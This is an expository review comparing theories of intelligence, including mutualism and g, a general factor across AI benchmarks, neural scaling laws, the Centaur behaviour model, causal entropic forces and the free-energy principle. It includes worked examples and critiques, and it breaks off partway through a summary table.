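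Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, raise a related objection to a newer study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. They couldn't get the original data, so they simulated scores with the same correlations and fitted five models. One was the original model run backwards in time. If one ability raises another, reversing time should turn the gain into a loss, but the sign of the effect didn't change. A model with no direct influence between the abilities also fitted very well. Sorjonen and colleagues have made a similar case against the 2017 study.

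Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, point out that damage to a small area of cortex usually harms particular abilities and leaves the rest intact, which they conclude counts against mutualism. In the two-ability example, mutualism predicts that an injury that destroyed reasoning would lower vocabulary from 143 to 100. The finding fits some versions of Thomson's model, as well as models in which each test depends on *g* and on a separate, more specific ability. A supporter of mutualism could answer that abilities help each other only while they are growing, so damage in adulthood wouldn't spread to other abilities. That is plausible, but the equation doesn't include such a limit, and the supporter would have to say when the help stops.

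Training studies are closer to a proper intervention. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a review of 87 studies that trained people's working memory. Participants improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and by less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. If working memory were *g*, or strongly helped everything else, the gains should have spread further. Thomson's model predicts small gains elsewhere, since practice on one task would improve only a few of the abilities that other tests use. But some of these programmes lasted only 10 or 12 hours, which may be far too short to change a general ability.

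*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a geometric test. If everything except *g* is noise, people's true scores on any number of tests must lie along one line, whereas Thomson's model allows them to lie anywhere. Researchers could average out the noise by testing the same people many times. However, Spearman also believed in abilities specific to each test, and those would also move true scores off the line.

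### One factor across AI benchmarks

Researchers now run the same analysis on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that a single factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation among 591 language models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar factor in more recent data. Krakauer's analysis found the largest share of variation explained by a single factor, but it covered the fewest models. These results are strong evidence against the assumption that every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) points out is implicit in many leaderboards.

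| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and benchmarks differ. They are mostly higher than those for people, which we would expect because later models tend to be better at everything, models learn from much of the same text, and companies tune them on well-known benchmarks. Removing the trend of improvement in later models lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than intelligence.

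Studies of fewer models can also give different results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study that found three related factors across 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so some of what looks like general ability may simply reflect scale.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. In the latest period he studied, from September 2024 to 2025, it accounted for 64% of the variation in scores. But that figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks. With so few models, the leading component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and usually accounts for much more.

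He also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but the subtraction itself produces almost all of the negative average. All five benchmarks had nearly equal loadings, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. The more interesting result is that two harder benchmarks, of competition mathematics and advanced science, were still positively correlated, as were simple arithmetic problems and programming.

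With people, nobody can hold everything else fixed and make a brain ten times larger. With language models, engineers can do almost exactly that.

### Neural scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

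In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by the physicist Jared Kaplan found that loss falls smoothly as models get larger and see more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that most people now use:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict every word a person will write. A and α describe how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and B and β do the same for limited data. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

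DeepMind used this work to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives

1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

after rounding. The company's earlier model, Gopher, was four times as large but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took a similar amount of computation. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla should therefore predict text slightly better, and it did. It also beat Gopher on most other tests.

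This contradicted the 2020 advice from Kaplan's group, which was that someone with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Two papers in 2024 traced most of the disagreement to details of the earlier work. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed out that Kaplan's group had used small models and left some parameters out of the count. Tomer Porian and colleagues blamed computation that the group had left out of its total, and settings that suited some model sizes better than others.

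The 2022 constants were also wrong. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered most of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They also noted that the original margins of error were far too narrow for a few hundred experiments. The corrected formula gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so it still correctly predicts that Chinchilla performs better, but the predicted gap is about half as large.

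The two fits differ most in E, the predicted lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. It is 1.69 in one fit and 1.82 in the other, although both follow the measured losses fairly closely. E is a fitted number that lies beyond anything the researchers observed, so it is not an established fact about human language. All five constants also depend on the training text, the way it is split into tokens and the type of network. The formula also assumes that no training text is repeated. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as using new text, but that further repetition helps less and less.

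Simon and colleagues, who argue for a physics-like theory of neural networks, list scaling laws alongside Kepler's and Boyle's laws as simple empirical laws. The comparison is reasonable because a scaling law, like Balmer's formula for hydrogen, has constants fitted to data. It does more than Balmer's formula in one way, because engineers can change the model size N or the dataset size D and it correctly predicts the new loss. But it can't predict the effect of better data or a new type of network, since neither appears in it.

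### Where the curve comes from

Several groups have tried to derive the curve from something more basic. They all knew it was a power law and set out to produce one, so matching the curve is weak evidence for any one derivation. Each derivation's other predictions are more useful for judging it.

Yasaman Bahri and colleagues (2021) start from the gaps between training examples. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways. Halving the gap between neighbouring examples then takes 2^d times as many examples. If the network fills each gap with roughly straight pieces, its error is proportional to the square of the gap, and a loss based on squared error is proportional to the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as

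D^(−4/d)

With β = 0.37, d would be about 11. This account predicts that data with more dimensions will give a flatter curve, and the researchers confirmed this on artificial data whose dimension they controlled. It also predicts similar exponents for model size and data. For real text, though, nobody has a reliable way to measure d independently, so it can act as a free parameter.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those used most often. Suppose the share of predictions that need the kth skill is proportional to 1/k². After learning 10 skills, a network lacks the right skill for 5.8% of predictions, and after 100 skills for 0.6%. Learning ten times as many skills cuts failures to about a tenth, so the failure rate follows a power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial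 task on which networks behaved this way. In real language models, they found that the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a certain model size, while on others it declined gradually.

Their theory also links the two exponents by β = α / (1 + α). On the original 2022 fit, this gives 0.25, close to the reported 0.28. On the corrected fit, it gives 0.26, but the estimate is 0.37. The corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are much closer to the equality that Bahri's group predicted. Correcting a few constants therefore changed which theory looked better. One pair of exponents from one collection of text isn't enough to decide between the theories, but it does show that the general shape of the curve had hardly tested either theory.

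Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the curve from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept is a direction in a space of m dimensions, where m is the network's width. Two random directions in that space have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If confusion between concepts causes most of the loss, doubling the width should halve that part of it, almost regardless of how common each concept is. In several families of openly available language models, they found that loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.9, close to the predicted 1/m.

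If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width m, its number of parameters N grows as m³. A loss proportional to 1/m is then proportional to N^(−1/3), which is close to the fitted exponents of 0.34 and 0.35. Under this theory, adding layers without widening the network should do little for this part of the loss, whereas the standard formula counts all parameters alike. In a small artificial network, the researchers increased or reduced superposition by changing a training setting, and the exponent changed as they expected. An equivalent experiment on a large language model would test the theory more strongly than another fit to the curve.

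### From loss to abilities

Even with a perfect formula for loss, we wouldn't know what a model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a single mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. A steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in the abilities of language models came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. This explains why scores jump, but users still need to know when a jump will come, because they care whether the whole answer is right.

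OpenAI made both kinds of prediction in advance for GPT-4, a model it released in 2023. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the company reported that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one task about judging past decisions, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

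Loss on ordinary text also leaves out much of what happens after the initial training. Companies now train models further on problems with checkable answers and let them reason at length before they reply. Both methods can greatly improve results in mathematics and programming, but L(N, D) does not account for them.

One approach predicts performance from the general factor instead of the loss. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that within a family of similar models, the leading component of benchmark scores rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, though families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation. This finding connects the two summaries and gives the general factor in AI at least one known cause, but it doesn't explain why more computation improves such different abilities at once.

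### Centaur

Centaur is a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, and it was not designed to be short. Marcel Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) collected data from 160 experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and problems of learning and decision-making, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. They then trained Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict the choices. To save computation, they left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to about 0.15% of the total.

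The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for plain Llama. Centaur also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third option, or moved to logical reasoning, which the training data didn't include.

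*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) praises the dataset but argues that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, such as kinds of memory and ways of learning, that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or to repeat actions more often because they brought no reward. Centaur's method could learn to predict people who behaved in these ways as easily as it predicts real people.

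Jeffrey Bowers and several colleagues found examples of this. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. When asked to respond quickly, it could give a reaction time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a human. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the instructions for some tasks, and Centaur still predicted people's choices surprisingly well. It may have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, rather than on the task description.

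Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every human choice in its data. That exaggerates the problem, because Meta had already trained nearly all of those parameters on other text. Centaur adds about 100 million, or ten for every choice. That is still a lot, but the tests on new participants and new tasks are a reasonable check against overfitting. Their stronger objection is that many of the original experiments used pictures or timed responses, while Centaur received only a written version, and nobody has given people that written version to see whether they behave the same way.

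The *Nature* paper partly answers the main objection. An early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version presents it as a step towards a theory and gives an example of a possible next step. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team used a different language model to generate a possible description of how people decided. According to this description, people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

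The researchers turned this into a short mathematical model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the short model got wrong. In many of these, people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. They therefore changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations at once. The new model, which a person can read, predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

In this use, Centaur estimates how predictable people are, and researchers can use that estimate to see how much a simple model misses. Centaur doesn't need human-like mechanisms for this, so the objection about cognition matters much less. The explanation, if there is one, comes from the short rule. Researchers could test that rule by changing how reliable the best expert is and checking whether people switch sides when the rule predicts they will.

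## Models derived from a single principle

Researchers arrived at the general factor, scaling laws and Centaur by collecting data and then looking for an explanation. Supporters of two other proposals started with an equation and derived intelligent behaviour from it. These proposals are causal entropic forces, which keep many futures open, and the free-energy principle, which is about avoiding surprise.

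### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Entropy measures how many arrangements are available, and physicists call a pull of this kind an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied the idea to paths instead of arrangements. A path is one complete course of events over a fixed length of time. They defined the causal path entropy of a present state X as

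S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ P(path given X) × ln P(path given X), summed over every path of duration τ that starts at X

and the causal entropic force as

F(X, τ) = T_c × (gradient of S_c at X)

Here k_B is a constant from the physics of heat, and the gradient gives the direction in which S_c rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The original formula has an integral instead of a sum because real paths are continuous. The two free parameters are the horizon τ, which sets how far ahead the paths run, and the "causal path temperature" T_c, which sets the strength of the force.

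Suppose a particle moves along a corridor of five squares. At each step it moves one square left or right with equal probability, except that from an end square it can only move inward. Over two steps, there are four equally likely paths from the middle square and two from an end square. In units of k_B, the path entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 in the middle, 1.04 one square away, and ln 2 = 0.69 at the ends. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle, where it has the most possible futures. The force is zero if the dynamics are the same at every position or if the horizon shrinks to zero. It is also zero if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one future.

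Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems:

| Simulation | What the force acted on | What happened | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle in a box | The particle | It moved to the centre | The walls |
| Cart and pole | The cart only | The cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it | The pole's mechanics and a horizon longer than half a swing |
| Tool use | A large disc standing for an animal | It knocked a small disc into a tube, which freed another small disc | A tube too narrow for the large disc, a "tool" that fitted, and an object stuck inside |
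| Cooperation | Two discs in separate compartments | They pushed down together on two handles joined by a string and brought an object within reach | Masses and drag that made joint pulling much stronger, and starting positions that made timing matter |

The pole ends up upright because the cart can then easily send it to any other angle. The last two simulations copy tests that researchers had used with chimpanzees, crows, rooks and elephants. The discs solved them partly because path entropy counts the possible movements of every object in the system, including the trapped one. A stuck object can move in few ways, so freeing it raises the total. A hungry crow will work harder to get food out of a tube than a pebble, but the formula gives the same value to freeing either one if they move alike.

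In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross said that the software "self-determines what its own objective is" and called the work a "grand unified theory of intelligence". Nobody programmed the large disc to free the small one, but the designers chose the objects, decided which of them the force would move, and set the horizon and the strength. Interesting behaviour appeared only if the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale and the force was strong enough to overcome the system's internal energies. To make the pole stand up, a designer therefore has to know roughly how long it takes to swing and how much energy it takes to lift.

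### Kappen's objection

Hilbert Kappen, who works on the mathematics of control, argued in a short *Comment* (2013) that the formula gives no force at all in these simulations. He considered systems that move in separate time steps, with a random kick at each step, where the next state depends only on the present one. The entropy of a whole path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps. If a kick follows a bell curve with variance ν, its step contributes

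½ ln(2πν) + ½

The position does not appear in this expression. If ν is the same everywhere, as it was in all four simulations, every starting point has the same path entropy, so the gradient is zero. This holds however short the time steps are.

A small change to the corridor produces the same result. If the particle at an end square either moves inward or stays put, with equal probability, it has two equally likely options at every square. Every square then has four equally likely two-step paths and a path entropy of 1.39. The force disappears even though the walls remain, because in the first version it came from a rule that reduced the randomness at the walls.

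Wissner-Gross and Freer's particles bounced elastically off the walls. Kappen points out that a bounce only replaces a path with its mirror image, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Treating time as continuous doesn't help, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. One can instead measure entropy relative to a reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify one. Kappen allows that his argument may fail if the entropy leaves out some of the system's variables. This exception might apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not to the box or pole examples.

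The simulated objects did move as described. If Kappen is right, their motion came from something other than the published formula, perhaps from the way the program estimated the force. That would be a serious problem for a theory whose main attraction is a single equation. Canessa (2013) made a smaller complaint in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, saying that he had published the main relations about a decade earlier for a simpler model.

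### What finds the futures

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that they complained, among other things, that the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and that this helps them find out which features matter. He thought the paper itself was modest, but he came to share some of the critics' doubts after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. According to the video, the software could earn money trading stocks, but Ball couldn't tell whether it had made any or had only done well in a simple simulation.

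Ball's defence is fair but limited. A "what if" model can show that a rule is enough to produce some behaviour, but not that crows follow the rule.

Davis thought the disagreement was partly between disciplines. Physicists might be attracted to a parsimonious equation that produces something like elementary intelligence. He said psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony", which useful theories in their fields seldom have.

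The equation is also less simple than it looks, because using it requires finding the possible futures. An agent that chooses between two actions 30 times has more than a billion possible paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent might learn a model of its world, use it to generate a sample of futures, and estimate the force from those. But learning such a model and using it quickly are a large part of what people want a theory of intelligence to explain. The simulated discs did not have to learn anything, because the program already contained the exact laws of their world. A crow has to see the tube, notice that a stick is the right size, and work out what will happen if it pushes. AIXI, the ideal agent derived from universal induction, at least includes a rule for learning about its world, although no computer can follow that rule.

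A supporter could answer that the theory describes what intelligent agents aim for, not how they achieve it. The theory must then be judged against other accounts of what they aim for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent with almost any goal will tend to keep its options open, because options help it reach that goal. It will also try to reduce its competitors' options, as players do in the board game Othello. The four simulations therefore don't distinguish an agent that values options for their own sake from one that values them as a means to another goal.

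The two should behave differently when reaching a goal uses up options. A chess player who cared only about keeping possibilities open on the board would have no reason to checkmate the opponent, because that ends the game. People save money partly to keep their options open, but most eventually spend it.

### Later work on open futures

Direct tests of causal entropic forces on animals seem scarce. The closest is probably *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which derives a rule for how a group should divide between two options. Suppose that one option leads to three of four possible future paths and the other leads to one, but a group of eight animals doesn't know which is which. If the group maximises its path entropy averaged over the two cases, the number choosing option A follows a mixture of two bell-like distributions, centred on six and two. The group then splits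 evenly only 9% of the time, compared with 27% if each animal tossed a coin, so an observer might conclude that the animals were following one another.

*Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate the path entropy at their current position and move in the direction that increases it. It cites earlier work in which populations of such agents formed spatial patterns.

Other researchers have proposed related goals that avoid some of the problems. One is empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions provide about what it will observe later. If an agent has four buttons and each reliably lights a different lamp, its empowerment is 2 bits. If one of the four lamps lights at random whichever button it presses, the outcomes are just as varied, but its empowerment is zero. Path entropy does not distinguish between these cases, so it can reward an agent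 for seeking out noise.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle. According to the latter principle, agents try to take as many different paths through their possible actions and states as they can, and things like food matter because they let agents keep doing this. Agents avoid death because it leaves them with no variety. Kiefer argues that such agents look purposeful only because the model contains a hidden survival instinct, which comes from how the modeller separates actions from states. He also notes an apparent conflict between seeking varied outcomes and minimising surprise, as agents do under the free-energy principle.

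### The free-energy bound

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed the free-energy principle since the early 2000s. Its central quantity comes from a standard method for approximating Bayesian inference.

Let o be an observation and s a hidden state of the world that might have caused it. The agent has a generative model, P(o, s), which gives the probability of each combination. The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), so improbable observations have a high surprise. The agent also has a belief, Q(s), which is a probability for each hidden state. The free energy is

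F = Σ Q(s) × ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)], summed over every s

Since P(o, s) = P(s given o) × P(o), this becomes

F = Σ Q(s) × ln [Q(s) / P(s given o)] − ln P(o)

The sum measures how far the belief is from the correct Bayesian answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the belief is exactly right. The free energy is therefore never less than the surprise.

Suppose a mouse hears a rustle in the grass. Before the rustle, its model gave a 20% chance that a fox was nearby. The chance of a rustle is 90% with a fox and 20% without one. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and its surprise is −ln 0.34 = 1.08. If the mouse keeps its estimate of a fox at 20%, the free energy is 1.31. If it raises the estimate to 90%, the free energy is 1.40. The free energy reaches its minimum of 1.08 when the estimate is 53%, which is the probability given by Bayes's rule.

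The mouse could have applied Bayes's rule directly because there are only two hidden states. With 50 yes-or-no unknowns, it would have to add up about a million billion combinations. An agent can avoid that sum by starting with a rough belief and adjusting it to lower F, a method that machine learning engineers also use.

The mouse can't bring F below 1.08 by changing its belief, but it can act to change what it observes next. Silence has a probability of 0.66 and a surprise of only 0.42. If the mouse runs somewhere quieter, it can expect less surprise.

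### The principle and its process theories

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) goes beyond ordinary statistics to make a claim about physical systems. It concerns systems with a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates inside from outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning the state of the inside gives us no more information about the outside. A cell's membrane is the usual example. According to the principle, the inside of such a system behaves as if it held beliefs about the outside and adjusted them to lower free energy.

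The words "as if" make the principle hard to test. The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and says this is widely accepted. Many defenders agree that it is mathematics and that no experiment could refute it. But they say experiments can test process theories, which are proposals about how a particular system lowers its free energy.

Predictive coding is the best-known process theory of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back the errors. The brain also estimates each signal's reliability, which the theory calls precision. Suppose a higher area predicts a brightness of 10 and the signal from the eyes is 14. The estimate moves to 12 if the two are equally reliable, and to 13 if the signal from the eyes is three times as reliable. On this account, paying attention to something means giving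 its prediction errors more weight.

Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, assign these jobs to particular cells. Cells in the upper layers of the cortex send errors forward, and cells in the deep layers send predictions back. They also link different kinds of precision to different chemicals, such as acetylcholine for the reliability of the senses. These claims could turn out to be false. But most of the findings they cite were already known, so they are weaker evidence than a successful new prediction.

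If researchers found that the errors and predictions travelled the other way, predictive coding would need revision but the free-energy principle would not, because some other circuit could also lower free energy. The success of predictive coding therefore does little to support the principle. Psychologists had the same problem with Bayesian models of the mind, because no single model's success could show that minds in general are Bayesian.

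*A preposterous principle* defends the breadth of the free-energy principle by comparing it with evolution, which biologists also apply to every living thing. But natural selection depends on conditions that biologists can check. Organisms must vary, the variations must be heritable, and some must help the organisms reproduce. A population of clones would not evolve by selection until mutations appeared. The comparison would help the free-energy principle if its conditions were as clear and easy to check.

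### The dark room

If animals avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but most do not. Defenders of the idea reply that surprise depends on the animal's model, which includes being fed and warm. An animal starving in the dark is therefore in a very surprising state.

They also distinguish the free energy of a present observation from the expected free energy of a plan. For each step of a plan, Kiefer's version of this quantity amounts to

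G = (expected value of −ln P(o)) − (expected information gain)

where P(o) now gives high probability to outcomes the animal prefers. Suppose it gives 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, and there is food behind one of two bushes. If the animal stays in the dark room, it will certainly go hungry and learn nothing, so G is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If it tries a bush, it has an even chance of eating, and the first term falls to 1.20. It also learns where the food is, which is worth ln 2 = 0.69. G is then 0.51, so the animal should leave the room.

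The reply works, but it depends mostly on the preferences. If P(o) assigned a probability of 0.9 to darkness and silence, the same formula could keep the animal in the room. Kiefer acknowledges that in practice these preferences function like a reward that the modeller adds by hand. Anyone can turn a list of utilities U(o) into preferences by making P(o) proportional to e^U(o). The first term of G is therefore as flexible as expected utility theory unless someone measures the preferences separately.

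The second term is more distinctive because it implies that an animal should give up a little food to learn a fact it can never use, whereas an agent that only maximised expected utility would not. Experimenters could compare the two theories this way if they first measured the animal's food preferences.

### Problems in the derivation

A principle may rest on faulty mathematics even if no experiment can refute it. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked the original argument step by step and found that Friston and his colleagues had defined a Markov blanket in two non-equivalent ways. One definition requires that inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, while the other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state.

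Two friends who communicate only by letter meet the first definition but not the second. Even after reading today's letter, someone can still learn about one friend's thoughts from the other's, because both remember earlier letters.

Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to a central lemma, according to which the motion of such a system can always be rewritten as a descent on free energy. A later step was also wrong. The gap between the system's "belief" and the Bayesian answer has a slope of zero, but this doesn't mean that the gap is zero, so it doesn't follow that the belief is correct. A newer version of the argument adds an assumption that avoids some of the trouble. But in their linear systems, this assumption stops the "sensory" states from directly affecting the inside, so it is doubtful whether these states are sensory at all.

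Biehl and colleagues left open whether someone could fix these problems. They also said their criticisms don't affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. Most applications of active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, make this assumption.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined the simplest suitable systems, which have weak, linear connections and random noise. They found that the principle's conditions hold only for a very narrow range of settings, which require a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

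They also found a confusion between two averages in the argument. If half of all the cars that pass a sign at exactly 60 km/h are speeding up and half are slowing down, their average acceleration is zero. Someone who has watched one of those cars for the past minute can predict its speed much better than someone who knows only the average. Similarly, an average over every history that leads to the present blanket state is little help in predicting what one animal with one history will do next.

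Two comments on this critique conceded part of it. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that an important equation was ambiguous, but said that Aguilera and colleagues had misread the relation between surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the critique's derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual version is inappropriate for certain simple systems and conjectured that a version about whole paths instead of states would work more widely. Friston has since adopted a version about paths. It may well be an improvement, but it was reasonable for critics to test the older version, since that was what its supporters had published.

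### Neurons in a dish

In the most direct experimental test, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. The task resembled listening to two people talking at once. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 electrodes delivered pulses that mixed them. Half of the electrodes followed the first source 75% of the time and the second source 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The team repeated a sequence of 256 patterns 100 times.

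Many of the neurons came to respond mainly to one source, although they received no separate signal that there were two. A drug that blocks a common form of learning in synapses reduced this effect.

The team modelled the cells as a simple neural network whose cost function has the same mathematical form as free energy. In this model, a neuron's readiness to fire corresponds to its prior belief that a source is on. The model learned well with a prior of 50% and badly with 20% or 80%. Diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, and bicuculline, which makes them more excitable, both impaired the cells' learning, as the team had predicted from the model. But many neuroscientists would have guessed, even without the model, that a large change in excitability would disrupt learning. If they had given that result an 80% chance, it would favour the model over their guess by a likelihood ratio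 of at most 1.25 to 1.

A better test used responses from the first 10 sessions to predict the other 90. Although the connections kept changing, their predicted strengths were within 4% of the estimated strengths, by the team's measure of error, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in the last session. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such experiments, calls the work the most direct evidence yet that networks of this kind perform approximate Bayesian inference.

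It is less clear that the predictions succeeded because of the free-energy principle. They follow from the network's equations, which include a familiar rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Someone could get the same numbers from these equations without knowing about free energy. Isomura and colleagues themselves say that any network whose activity and learning minimise a shared cost can be described as performing Bayesian inference. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out more generally that a surprise can equal a minimised free energy without any physical system performing inference. The experiment is good evidence for a particular learning rule in a dish of neurons. It did not test action, because the cells' responses didn't affect the input they received next.

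### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics mostly object that the theory can fit too many results. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, writes that active inference "may explain everything while predicting nothing". He complains that terms such as "prior" and "precision" change meaning from one paper to another, and that researchers often choose priors after seeing the data. He also says that defenders call the inference a metaphor when asked how the brain performs it, then point to mechanisms when critics call the metaphor loose. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, goes further and calls the principle fundamentally unscientific, arguing that active inference is ordinary feedback control under another name.

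A thermostat illustrates this last complaint. It can be described as correcting the difference between the room's temperature and a setting of 20°C, or as expecting 20°C and acting to avoid surprise. Both descriptions predict that the heating will come on at 18°C, so no measurement can favour one over the other. The second might still suggest better experiments on animals, but its support would then come from their results, not from its ability to describe thermostats.

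Other critics think the theory misdescribes life. The philosopher Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) disputes the idea that a living system survives by consistently showing the same most likely pattern of activity. A caterpillar, for example, survives by turning into something very different. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) object that the theory needs a list of possible states fixed in advance, while evolution keeps producing organisms with possibilities nobody could have listed. A defender could include metamorphosis in the caterpillar's expected pattern, but it is harder to see how to include a kind of organism that doesn't exist yet.

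Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff argue that realism about these models is tenable, because predicting well is a normal reason to think a model contains some truth. This is reasonable for particular models that predict well, but their success may come from their specific assumptions rather than from the principle.

The book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) argues that explaining the mind by probabilistic inference involves simplifying it. Friston replied in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that the evidence for a model equals its accuracy minus its complexity, so a system that maximises this evidence will keep its own model simple and look as if it were making simplifying approximations. But other theories contain the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives the trade-off from the Price equation,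 which biologists use to describe natural selection, and describes that derivation as more transparent.

The six tests for whether a model explains give quite different results for the principle and for the model of cells in a dish:

| Test | Causal entropic forces | Free-energy principle | Model of the cultured neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out some outcomes | Yes, once someone fixes the horizon, the strength and the objects that count | Hardly any, by itself | Yes |
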